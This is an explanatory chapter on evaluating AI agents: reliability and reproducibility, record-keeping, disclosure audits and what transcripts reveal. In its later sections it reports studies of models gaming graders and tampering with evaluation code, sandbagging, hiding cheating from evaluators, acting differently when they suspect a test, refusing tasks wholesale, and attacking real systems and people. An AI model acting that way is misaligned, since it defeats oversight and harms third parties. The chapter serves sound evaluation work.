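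Consistency scores are the clearest evidence that reliability lags behind accuracy. The three least accurate agents score between 0.72 and 0.76, and the three most accurate between 0.77 and 0.84. Even this comparison needs care, because a weak agent can be consistent by failing the same tasks every time.

Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score rises with accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, and the correlation between the two scores is about 0.92. Part of this correlation comes from how predictability is scored. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so it looks more predictable as it solves more tasks, even though its confidence never distinguishes its successes from its failures. The evidence shows that accurate agents are more reliable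 than weak ones, but that some problems, especially inconsistency, have improved much less than accuracy.

The two benchmarks limit how far this conclusion extends. τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so a score of 70% has a standard error of up to 9 points, and small differences between models mean little. The researchers also used one scaffold per benchmark, and Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that another scaffold could change the ranking. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents could read some GAIA answers in a file or look them up online, and closed these loopholes for the final version.

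An outside reader who reviewed the 14-model version on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, questioned the equal weights in the overall score and the use of agents' own confidence ratings, and said the LLM judge's reliability was unproven. The reader also asked whether the metrics overlap so much that the score counts the same property twice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective and suggest that users look at the individual metrics that matter to them. They defend the confidence ratings as the only method available to ordinary users of commercial models.

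They also argue that agents can't yet be assumed reliable just because they are capable. An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from that, and evaluators keep writing harder tasks.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps the framework's four groups and adds recoverability and governability, two properties for agents that act on outside systems or remember past work. Methods for measuring reliability are still developing, but evaluators can repeat some tasks and report pass^k next to the average without accepting a particular overall score.

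## Recording and reporting an evaluation so that others can check it

Suppose the hospital's best model got 129 of the 150 final questions right, and the hospital publishes a score of 86%. A second hospital is considering the same model and wants to check the score first. It could recompute the score from the saved answers, rerun the same evaluation, or test the model with its own questions. People call all three "reproducing" a result, but each requires different materials and catches different mistakes.

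### Three ways to check a score

The easiest way to check an evaluation is to recompute its results, which doesn't require running the model. Anyone who has the mark for every question can recalculate the average and its margin of uncertainty. If they also have the model's answers and the marking guide, they can mark the answers again, for instance after finding that the answer key gives an outdated dose.

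Rerunning an evaluation means putting the same questions to the same model with the same software and settings, which is roughly what the EU Code means by reproducibility. It can expose a lucky run or a setting that the hospital forgot to report. The new score will rarely match the original exactly, but the gap should usually be smaller than you would expect from the published confidence interval, because that interval also accounts for the variation from using different questions.

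The second hospital can run a different evaluation without any of the first hospital's files, as long as the claim is precise enough to test. It could collect questions from its own doctors and have them mark the answers. This is the best way to find a flaw in the test, since a rerun repeats the flaw. If someone reran SWE-bench Verified, for example, its faulty tests would reject the same working code again. But disagreement between the two hospitals' results is harder to interpret, because their doctors may ask about different things.

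If a company withdraws a hosted model, outsiders can no longer rerun the evaluation or run a new one on that model. They can still recompute the original score if someone saved the model's answers.

A model that changes without notice causes more confusion, because the rerun appears to work. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) points out that providers silently redirect a model's name to a newer version, so two papers that report results for "gpt-4o" several months apart may describe different models. If both papers give the date of the run and the provider publishes a list of changes, a reader can at least check the dates against that list.

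The hospital runs its models on its own computers, so it can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the weights. If it also used a hosted LLM judge, it should save the judge's marks and explanations, because it may not be able to get them again.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), its answers to the same question still vary somewhat, partly because of how providers batch requests.

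Batching matters because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds to 101.

Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model performs billions of these operations for each token. Providers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding may determine which one the model picks.

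Each token depends on the ones before it, so a single different word can change the rest of the answer. This rarely matters for a multiple-choice question, but an agent might open a different file at step 3 and fail a task it solved the day before. An evaluator who uses a hosted model therefore can't guarantee that a rerun will produce the same text, and the saved transcript is the only exact record of the original attempt.

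### What to record

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists most of what an evaluator should keep, including separate logs for the tested model and the judge. Moghadasi and Ghaderi add the date of the run and a fixed identifier for the sandbox. The table shows what can go wrong when each item is missing.

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
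|---|---|
| Exact model version and run date | Readers may compare two different models that share a name |
| Provider and serving software | A fault in the serving looks like a weakness of the model |
| Version of the benchmark, scaffold and grading code | Two evaluators get different scores and can't find out why |
| Digest of the sandbox (a code calculated from its contents) | A rerun may use different software, because a name such as "latest" can point to a new sandbox |
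| Full prompts | Nobody can tell whether the model misunderstood an ambiguous instruction |
| Temperature, reasoning effort, budgets and number of attempts | A score of 70% might mean one try per item or the best of five |
| Result for each item | Nobody can compare two models item by item, or remove a faulty item from the score |
| Logs of the tested model | A refusal, a crash and a wrong answer all look like a 0 |
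| Logs of the judge, with its version and prompt | Nobody can tell whether the model or the judge made the mistake |
| Purpose of each run | Someone may report a tuning run as the final result |

Differences in evaluation code can have a large effect on scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older open model with published MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 from two evaluators who used different evaluation software.

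Moghadasi and Ghaderi started their study after a similar experience. They found two scores on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, for what seemed to be the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and learned that the evaluators had used different scaffolds. But they couldn't easily tell which version of the official scaffold one evaluator had used, because the scaffold's version label had since changed.

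A record also has to define the metric. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

perplexity = e^(total prediction error ÷ number of units)

Some evaluation software computes perplexity per token and some computes it per word. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A reader who saw only the two figures might conclude that one version of the model was much worse.

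With item-level results, researchers can find the causes of such differences. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's public collection, and compared each item's score with the official one. On one reasoning benchmark, the official answers from the open model Pythia were empty and all scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, a change in the data-processing software had reordered the data, so the two runs used different examples. Neither cause could have been identified from total scores. On a third benchmark, about 92% of the item scores agreed, and ordinary randomness could explain the disagreements.

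Most of this record-keeping takes almost no effort if the evaluation software does it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source agents save a summary of the settings and results after every run. Keeping such records is established practice in software engineering, but publishing them with a benchmark score is much less common.

### How much evaluators disclose

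Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited 12 papers that introduced well-known benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, and four are older "classical" ones, such as MMLU, where the model only answers questions. One auditor went through each paper and its code repository once and scored each of five fields as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed).

| Field | Agent benchmarks | Classical benchmarks |
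|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, tools, limits and sandbox | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model, sampling settings and run date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Number of failures of each type | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean of the papers' overall scores | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper reported what it cost to run the models, and none gave a digest for its sandbox. AgentBench scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, while SWE-bench and GAIA scored 0.20. The auditor found many omissions but no false statements. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that automatic record-keeping would help more than stricter peer review.

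The figures are rough because twelve famous papers are not a representative sample, and the auditor had to score two of them from the abstract and repository when the full text failed to load. The scoring was also uneven. Under the written rules, naming the sampling method and the number of attempts counts as full disclosure of the settings. SWE-bench's paper names both but got 0.5 because it didn't name the serving software, while AgentBench also left that out and got 1. MBPP, a classical benchmark, got full marks on the cost criterion for reporting the computing power used in training, while SWE-bench got 0 for reporting much the same thing.

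The main finding holds despite these problems. Leaving out cost for all 12 papers narrows the gap between the two groups only from 0.28 to 0.24. By Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores, the average for agents would be 0.36 without the scaffold field, which contradicts their suggestion that this field lowers the average. A low score means that readers would struggle to repeat an evaluation, not that the evaluation was poor. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so readers can learn little from it about how companies report their results on them today.

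Batzner and colleagues collected more than 200,000 results from more recent reports and found that only 2% named the platform that served the model. That figure mostly reflects a few very large sources. When each of the 31 source formats counts equally, an average of 27% of results name the platform and 23% give the temperature.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

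The two analyses are not independent, because Reuel and colleagues took their results from Batzner and colleagues' database. Much of that data comes from leaderboards and papers, so a field may be blank because nobody copied over a setting that the original evaluator published. The share of results that nobody could rerun is therefore probably lower than 96.5%, but it would have to be much lower to be reassuring.

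### Do developers exaggerate their scores?

When only the developer has reported a score, readers have to decide whether to trust it. Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with those from its own runs for one leading model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
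| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark but weaker evidence against small ones, because a published score had to differ from Epoch AI's by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be significant.

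Mistral's figure came from a third party, and the company endorsed it. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across the seven was 1.1 points. Chance could easily explain such a small difference, but so could a slight tendency to publish the higher-scoring of two runs.

Epoch AI's standard errors include uncertainty from the choice of questions, even though Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198. Comparing their results question by question would remove that uncertainty and give a more precise test, but developers would have to publish their item-level results.

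GPQA Diamond is easy to run the same way twice because its questions are multiple choice and need no tools. Close agreement between scores on it is therefore weak evidence that scores would agree as closely on agent benchmarks, where each developer may use its own scaffold.

### Formats for reporting results

Several groups have designed standard formats to make reports more complete. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for people choosing a model. Every Eval Ever is a file format and a shared database that let software read and compare results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for companies' reports on their tests for dangerous chemical and biological abilities.

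| Format | What goes in it | Who it is for | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCards | Languages and media tested; the ability, metric, prompting method and score for each benchmark; safety results | Developers releasing a model, and their users | No |
| Every Eval Ever | Who ran the evaluation, model, provider, settings, scores and uncertainty | Researchers, benchmark designers and leaderboard operators | Optional |
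| STREAM | Threat, items, grading, elicitation, number of runs, human baseline and conclusions | Companies writing safety reports, and outside reviewers | One example item and response |

Dhar and colleagues want developers to fill in an EvalCard when they release a model and display it wherever people can get the model. They made sample cards for three popular models and had difficulty finding consistent details. Their card for a small OLMo model gives a score of 72.3 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, with a footnote that the prompt was the "loose" version. A reader without technical training could read the card in a minute. But the format has no fields for the provider, the number of items or the margin of uncertainty, so readers can't recompute or rerun anything from a card alone.

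By May 2026, the Every Eval Ever database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* puts the total at about 230,000 results and estimates that reproducing them would cost up to $370,000. Contributors can attach a second file with the prompt, answer and score for each item and, for agents, the tool calls.

Researchers have used the data to study when benchmarks become saturated. Evaluation Cards, a website by Reuel and colleagues that is separate from EvalCards, also uses the data. The EvalEval Coalition runs the site, which shows missing fields as empty and separates developers' results from those of outsiders.

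Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records, which has helped it grow but means that many of its results can't be checked. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both. OpenEval, another database, is better suited to recomputing scores because it stores the model's input and response for every item, along with the scoring method and any judge model. It holds more than 8 million responses from 64 benchmarks.

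STREAM requires more explanation of what the results mean than the other formats do. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They want a company to explain which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, how it checked an automated grader, and how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. Companies can use a three-page template to write their reports, and outside reviewers can use the checklist to grade them. A report can get a high grade for being informative even if the tests it describes are weak.

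Some details of such tests could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies give these details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead. ISED also recommends that the level of disclosure vary by reader and that every evaluator declare its relationship with the developer.

None of the three formats in the table requires full transcripts, whose release is still an emerging practice.

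The hospital could write a short card for its doctors and a record in Every Eval Ever's format for other hospitals. The record would leave out the text of the questions but include the score for each one, so that other hospitals could recompute the average. If a second hospital wanted to mark the answers again, the first could show it the questions and answers privately.

### Claims that fit the evidence

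Many readers will see only the sentence that announces the result. Practice 3.3 of the NIST draft is to report qualified claims, which go no further than the evidence. Suppose the hospital's press office writes:

> Model X is the most accurate AI for clinical questions and is safe for doctors to use.

Model X got 129 of the 150 questions right, and the runner-up got 123. X got 14 questions right that the runner-up missed, and the runner-up got 8 right that X missed. A paired comparison gives X a lead of 4 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 10, so the lead could be due to chance. The hospital also tested only three models, which is too few to call any of them "the most accurate AI".

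"Clinical questions" is too broad if all the questions came from the emergency department. "Safe" has no support at all, because a score for accuracy counts a trivial slip and a fatal dose equally. The evidence would support something like this:

> The hospital tested three models on 150 questions from doctors in its emergency department, with one attempt per question. Model X (version 2.1, tested in November 2026) answered 86% correctly, with a 95% interval of 80% to 92%. The runner-up answered 82% correctly, and the difference could be due to chance. The test did not measure how harmful the wrong answers might be, so doctors should check every answer before acting on it.

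The new version is much longer, but each addition could change a reader's decision. A children's hospital would learn that the test may not apply to its patients, and a buyer would learn that the cheaper runner-up might be just as good.

According to Princeton University's comment to NIST, a model that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to act alone. The comment also warns against treating a single run as proof of a reliable ability.

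Claims that a model can't do something need similar care. A model that scores 10% on a test of dangerous biology may lack the knowledge, but it may also have refused to answer or run out of tokens. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of company reports often can't tell which explanation applies. A report should therefore say "the model did not plan the experiment with its safeguards on and a budget of 100,000 tokens" rather than "the model cannot plan the experiment". McCaslin and colleagues also want companies to state what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they wrote that down before the test.

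## What transcripts show that scores hide

When a model gets a low score, someone who reads the transcripts can usually tell whether it tried and failed, refused to answer or ran out of tokens.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected problems of this kind in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They read hundreds of logs from well-known agent benchmarks and compared their findings with reports by other evaluators, including METR and the British and US government institutes.

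### Three assumptions behind a score

A company that deploys an agent because it scored well assumes three things, and Kirgis and colleagues sort the problems by which assumption fails. The first is that the score reflects what the agent can do (internal validity). The second is that the agent can do the same in the company's own work (external validity). The third is that the agent won't do damage on the way to a correct result (safety evaluation).

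The same fault can fall under different headings, depending on what the evaluator claims. Suppose a hacking agent runs out of tokens halfway through a task. The score is too low if the evaluator wants to know how well the model can hack. If the question is what this agent does with this token budget, the score is right, but it may not predict what an attacker with more money could do.

### Scores that are too high

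An agent with a command line and web access can sometimes pass an item without doing what the item tests. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the stored transcripts of CAISI, the US centre, for such cases. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, even if the model breaks no stated rule. In "solution contamination" the agent finds the answer somewhere, and in "grader gaming" it satisfies the grader without doing the task.

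| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (attacks on known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

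All four figures are lower bounds, since a search can miss cases. Most are too small to change a conclusion, but the last is large enough to. If an agent passed 30% of its attempts on that benchmark, about a sixth of those passes could be crashes.

The figures also average over models. On Cybench, NIST found four passes that relied on an online solution, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. The benchmark has 40 tasks, so three such passes would have added 7.5 percentage points to GPT-5's score if it had attempted each task once, or 0.75 points if it had attempted each task ten times. Cheating by only some models can distort a comparison even when it is rare overall. NIST published these results in late 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current models cheat.

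Independent researchers have found similar cases. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts in total, and had language models check 1,634 of the transcripts. On AssistantBench, a test of web research, they found eight cases of an agent coming across the answer in a published copy of the dataset or in a paper. On two benchmarks of scientific programming, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

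A scaffold can leak answers too. One that came with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, included real test items among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues noticed this only after paying for the runs and excluded the results.

In more serious cases, agents have tampered with the evaluation itself. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2025 METR report of agents that changed the evaluation code so that it recorded a success whatever they did.

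Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. The institute reads transcripts before it publishes a score, and believes that no cheating has affected its published results. Reading transcripts takes time and doesn't always make an evaluation usable. The institute says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

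The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. In a study described by NIST, more capable models generally cheated more often on deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. UK AISI found no clear trend and thinks that cheating depends substantially on how a model was trained, as well as on its ability. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

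Even if the answer appears in an agent's search results, the agent may not have needed it. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) tested whether three small open models relied on such answers, using 135 questions. Each model answered every question under three conditions: with only the permitted information, with an added source that contained the right answer, and with a similar source that contained a wrong one. Scores were 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the right answer than with the wrong one, so the models did rely on the added sources. Part of that gap may come from the wrong answer misleading them.

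The experiment shows that planted answers change scores on average, but it can't show what would have happened in any single attempt. An evaluator can tell from a suspicious transcript that the agent saw the answer, but would have to rerun the item without the leak to find out whether the agent could have solved it anyway. Leaks can also hide real differences between models. The larger of two Qwen models scored 5.0 points higher than the smaller with the permitted information, but the lead disappeared when the right answer was available to both.

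### Scores that are too low

An agent can also fail an item that it could have solved. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, agents ran into obstacles such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the failed tasks on three benchmarks. Not all of these failures were necessarily unfair, because agents could get around many of the obstacles. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task.

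A better test is to remove the obstacle and run the items again. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, installed software packages that were missing from a cybersecurity benchmark, and performance rose by 10%.

Instructions can also lower scores. AssistantBench tells agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes left an answer blank because it wasn't sure it had enough information, even though it had found enough to answer correctly. The benchmark also asks agents to leave the answer blank when they can't find the information, but the scaffold asked for an answer with a separate marker. Some models submitted an explanation of why they weren't answering, which the grader marked as wrong.

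#### Refusals that count as failures

UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times each. An unusual number of one model's transcripts were about 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent the refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in its 710 attempts.

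This model never engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. If it had solved 35% of all attempts, it would have solved at least half of those it engaged with. Even that higher success rate would be uncertain as a measure of its ability, because the tasks it refused may have been harder or easier than the rest. UK AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model was able to solve the tasks it hadn't attempted.

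Some refusals are harder to recognise. Several models began a task, then stopped using their tools and wrote messages calling it impossible or requesting the user's help. On ten tasks that no model solved, such messages made up between 20% and 60% of all messages from three models. UK AISI calls these soft refusals, but a model may also give up because it is stuck. Changing the prompt to encourage the model to continue would help distinguish the two.

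The same review found that two models had barely used their reasoning mode even though the evaluators had set it to high, and nobody could have learned this from the pass rates.

#### Errors in the scoring

Sometimes an agent does a task correctly but the grader scores it incorrectly. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, Claude Opus 4.5's performance was underestimated by 17% because the grader accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers. METR and Kapoor first announced these errors in posts on X in 2025. Kirgis and colleagues don't specify whether the figures are percentage points or shares of the original result. With a 17% error, a model whose true score is 90% would get 73% in the first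 case and about 75% in the second.

A model may also answer wrongly on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. In one transcript that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore get some wrong. Evaluators cannot distinguish sandbagging from ignorance by the score alone.

### The airline benchmark with 25 faulty tasks

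Kirgis and colleagues demonstrate their approach on τ-bench Airline. In each of its 50 tasks, an agent acts as an airline's customer-service representative and a second language model plays the customer. The agent must look up bookings in a database, change them where necessary and follow a written policy. The grader checks the agent's actions against an answer key.

The study covered 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their average pass^5, the chance that five attempts at a task all succeed, was 20.8%.

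The researchers suspected that faults in the benchmark were partly responsible. They began with tasks on which fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded, and on which the more capable agents did relatively badly. Two language models then compared failed transcripts with the policy and the answer key. The researchers checked each task by hand and found errors in 25 of the 50.

| Kind of error | Tasks | Example |
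|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the policy | 9 | The key includes a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | They refer to a "wasted" certificate without defining it |
| The database or the grading is faulty | 8 | The key and the database give different dates of birth |

When a key conflicts with the policy, an agent that follows the rules fails the task, and one that breaks them may pass.

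Without the 25 faulty tasks, average pass^5 rose to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark had understated the agents' capability by about half.

But the agents hadn't solved any more tasks. The average rose because it was taken over 25 tasks instead of 50. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is equivalent to solving 10.4 tasks every time, and 40.0% over 25 tasks is equivalent to 10.0. The faulty tasks therefore contributed only 0.4, so the average agent's pass^5 on them was about 1.6%.

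Removing *any* 25 tasks that almost no agent passed would have doubled the score, even if the tasks were all fair but very hard. So the doubling doesn't show that these tasks were faulty. The evidence for that has to come from the errors found in them, most of which are specific enough for someone else to check. A wrong date of birth in the answer key, for example, would also explain why almost no agent passed.

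The way the researchers searched for faults is a bigger concern. They started from agents' failures and told the language models to skip any successful attempt. This is a good way to find faults that lower scores, but it could easily miss tasks that accept wrong answers. The corrected average may therefore be somewhat too high.

A team at Amazon had separately reviewed the same 50 tasks, which provides a partial check on the result. It flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that the first team flagged. Removing only those 20 would give an average between 33% and 35%. The original score was much too low either way, but whether the corrected score is double the original depends on the five tasks that only the first team flagged.

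Repairing the 25 faulty tasks and rerunning them would give a better estimate than dropping them, because the 40.0% reflects the agents' ability on all 50 tasks only if the repaired tasks would be about as hard as the others.

### Ability that does not carry over to use

Even a correct score may not predict how an agent performs in deployment. In 13 of the 25 sound τ-bench tasks, the simulated customer has instructions to press for something the policy forbids. Kirgis and colleagues used an LLM judge to find attempts in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

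Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. An airline would want to know this, because real customers may argue far more often than the simulated ones do. The ratio is a rough estimate, since it comes from only 13 tasks and relies on a language model as judge. Kirgis and colleagues predict that the more persuadable agents would do catastrophically worse with customers who set out to exploit them. That seems plausible, but their study didn't test it.

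Work that passes a test may also not be usable. Kirgis and colleagues cite a METR study that found software project maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench. Many were hard to read or ignored the project's standards. The tests only check whether code works, so a reviewer has to read the code to find such problems.

Transcripts can also reveal ability that a low score doesn't reflect. On SciCode, a very hard benchmark of scientific programming, agents that wrote their own tests tended to do better on intermediate steps, though agents almost never solved the whole problem. Across three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their own work were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and checking may be easier on easier tasks. To learn whether checking helps, an evaluator would have to tell some agents to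 check their work and compare them with others.

### Harm that a pass or a fail conceals

An agent can cause harm while completing a task. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which web agents had to follow a policy on safe actions. Nearly 40% of the successful attempts broke the policy.

Some failures are also much more harmful than others. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card, and others that charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount. If a benchmark counts these as ordinary errors, a company can learn very little from the score about what such an agent might cost it.

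One of UK AISI's cybersecurity tests was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake, so a table of scores would show only a failed task. But during the test, the model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to break into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The institute says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems.

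In UK AISI's tests, models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and they didn't reliably admit it when asked. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Evaluators therefore have to look at the actions in a transcript as well as the model's account of them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

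### Models that suspect a test

In some transcripts, the model writes that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It threatens external validity, because a model that behaves better when a task looks like a test will seem safer than it is.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

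#### Why silence proves little

A model may recognise a test without saying so in the transcript. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in UK AISI's testing, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous version identified 72% and disclosed its awareness in 11%. An evaluator who counted only these disclosures would have wrongly concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

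Developers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic did this for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined the transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested had shaped the model's behavior. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked this awareness to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

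The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Outsiders can't work this out from transcripts alone, because transcripts record only text and actions.

#### What awareness does to behaviour

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better, and its behaviour seems to depend on what it thinks the test is about. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

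A small experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts agents to take a shortcut and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. But the added line hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence, so the two findings may be compatible. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

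Evaluators therefore can't rely only on counting remarks about tests. They learn more by running the same items with and without such a line, or by comparing test behaviour with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

Bad behaviour can also be harmful when the model believes it is in a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets people through software they trust, against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

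Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results with other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

Many of these problems are faults in the benchmark, and evaluators could prevent some of them without reading transcripts by building better benchmarks. A careful reviewer could have found the mismatched date of birth in τ-bench before any agent attempted the task. Closing off the web would have kept agents from looking up answers on Cybench.

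Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can anticipate every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. Experience so far supports them. The leaked test items in the τ-bench scaffold came from the benchmark's official repository, and Kapoor and colleagues found them only by analysing transcripts after the runs. The benchmark that OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified also turned out to have many broken tasks.

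Some fixes would also ruin the test. AssistantBench measures web research, so an evaluator can't cut off web access to keep agents from finding leaked answers. Correcting an answer key won't stop a model from refusing, sandbagging or suspecting that it is being tested.

Better benchmarks should still leave fewer problems to find. An evaluator who has fixed 25 errors in τ-bench doesn't need to look for them again with every new model, but does need to check whether the new model has found a different way around the task.

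### Do only outcomes matter?

Another objection is that success should count however the agent achieves it. On this view, reaching the goal in an unexpected way is itself a skill, and evaluators shouldn't dictate how the agent works. They could test for specific dangers separately.

Whether an unexpected win should count depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Crashing the server on CVE-Bench shows that an agent can knock a website offline, but not that it can exploit a particular flaw, which might let an attacker steal data unnoticed.

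Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will perform elsewhere. An agent can solve a research test by finding the answers in a published dataset, but a company's own research questions have no published answer key. The company needs to know how the agent got its score to judge whether it would do as well on the company's questions.

The objection also doesn't account for how little of the outcome a grader checks. Using the wrong credit card is a costly outcome. If the benchmark's designer had thought of it, the grader could have checked for it, and no one would have needed the transcript. Separate tests for specific dangers have the same limitation, because someone must first know what the dangers are.

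The objection is mostly sound for the multiple-choice question about boiling points, however. The model has no tools and can't damage anything, so its answer is nearly all there is to evaluate.

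## How transcripts are analysed

If one model attempts each of Cybench's 40 hacking puzzles ten times, the evaluator has 400 transcripts, each of which may contain millions of tokens. Evaluators can't read all of this closely, so they read a small part and check the rest with scanners, which are automated checks for a given behaviour.

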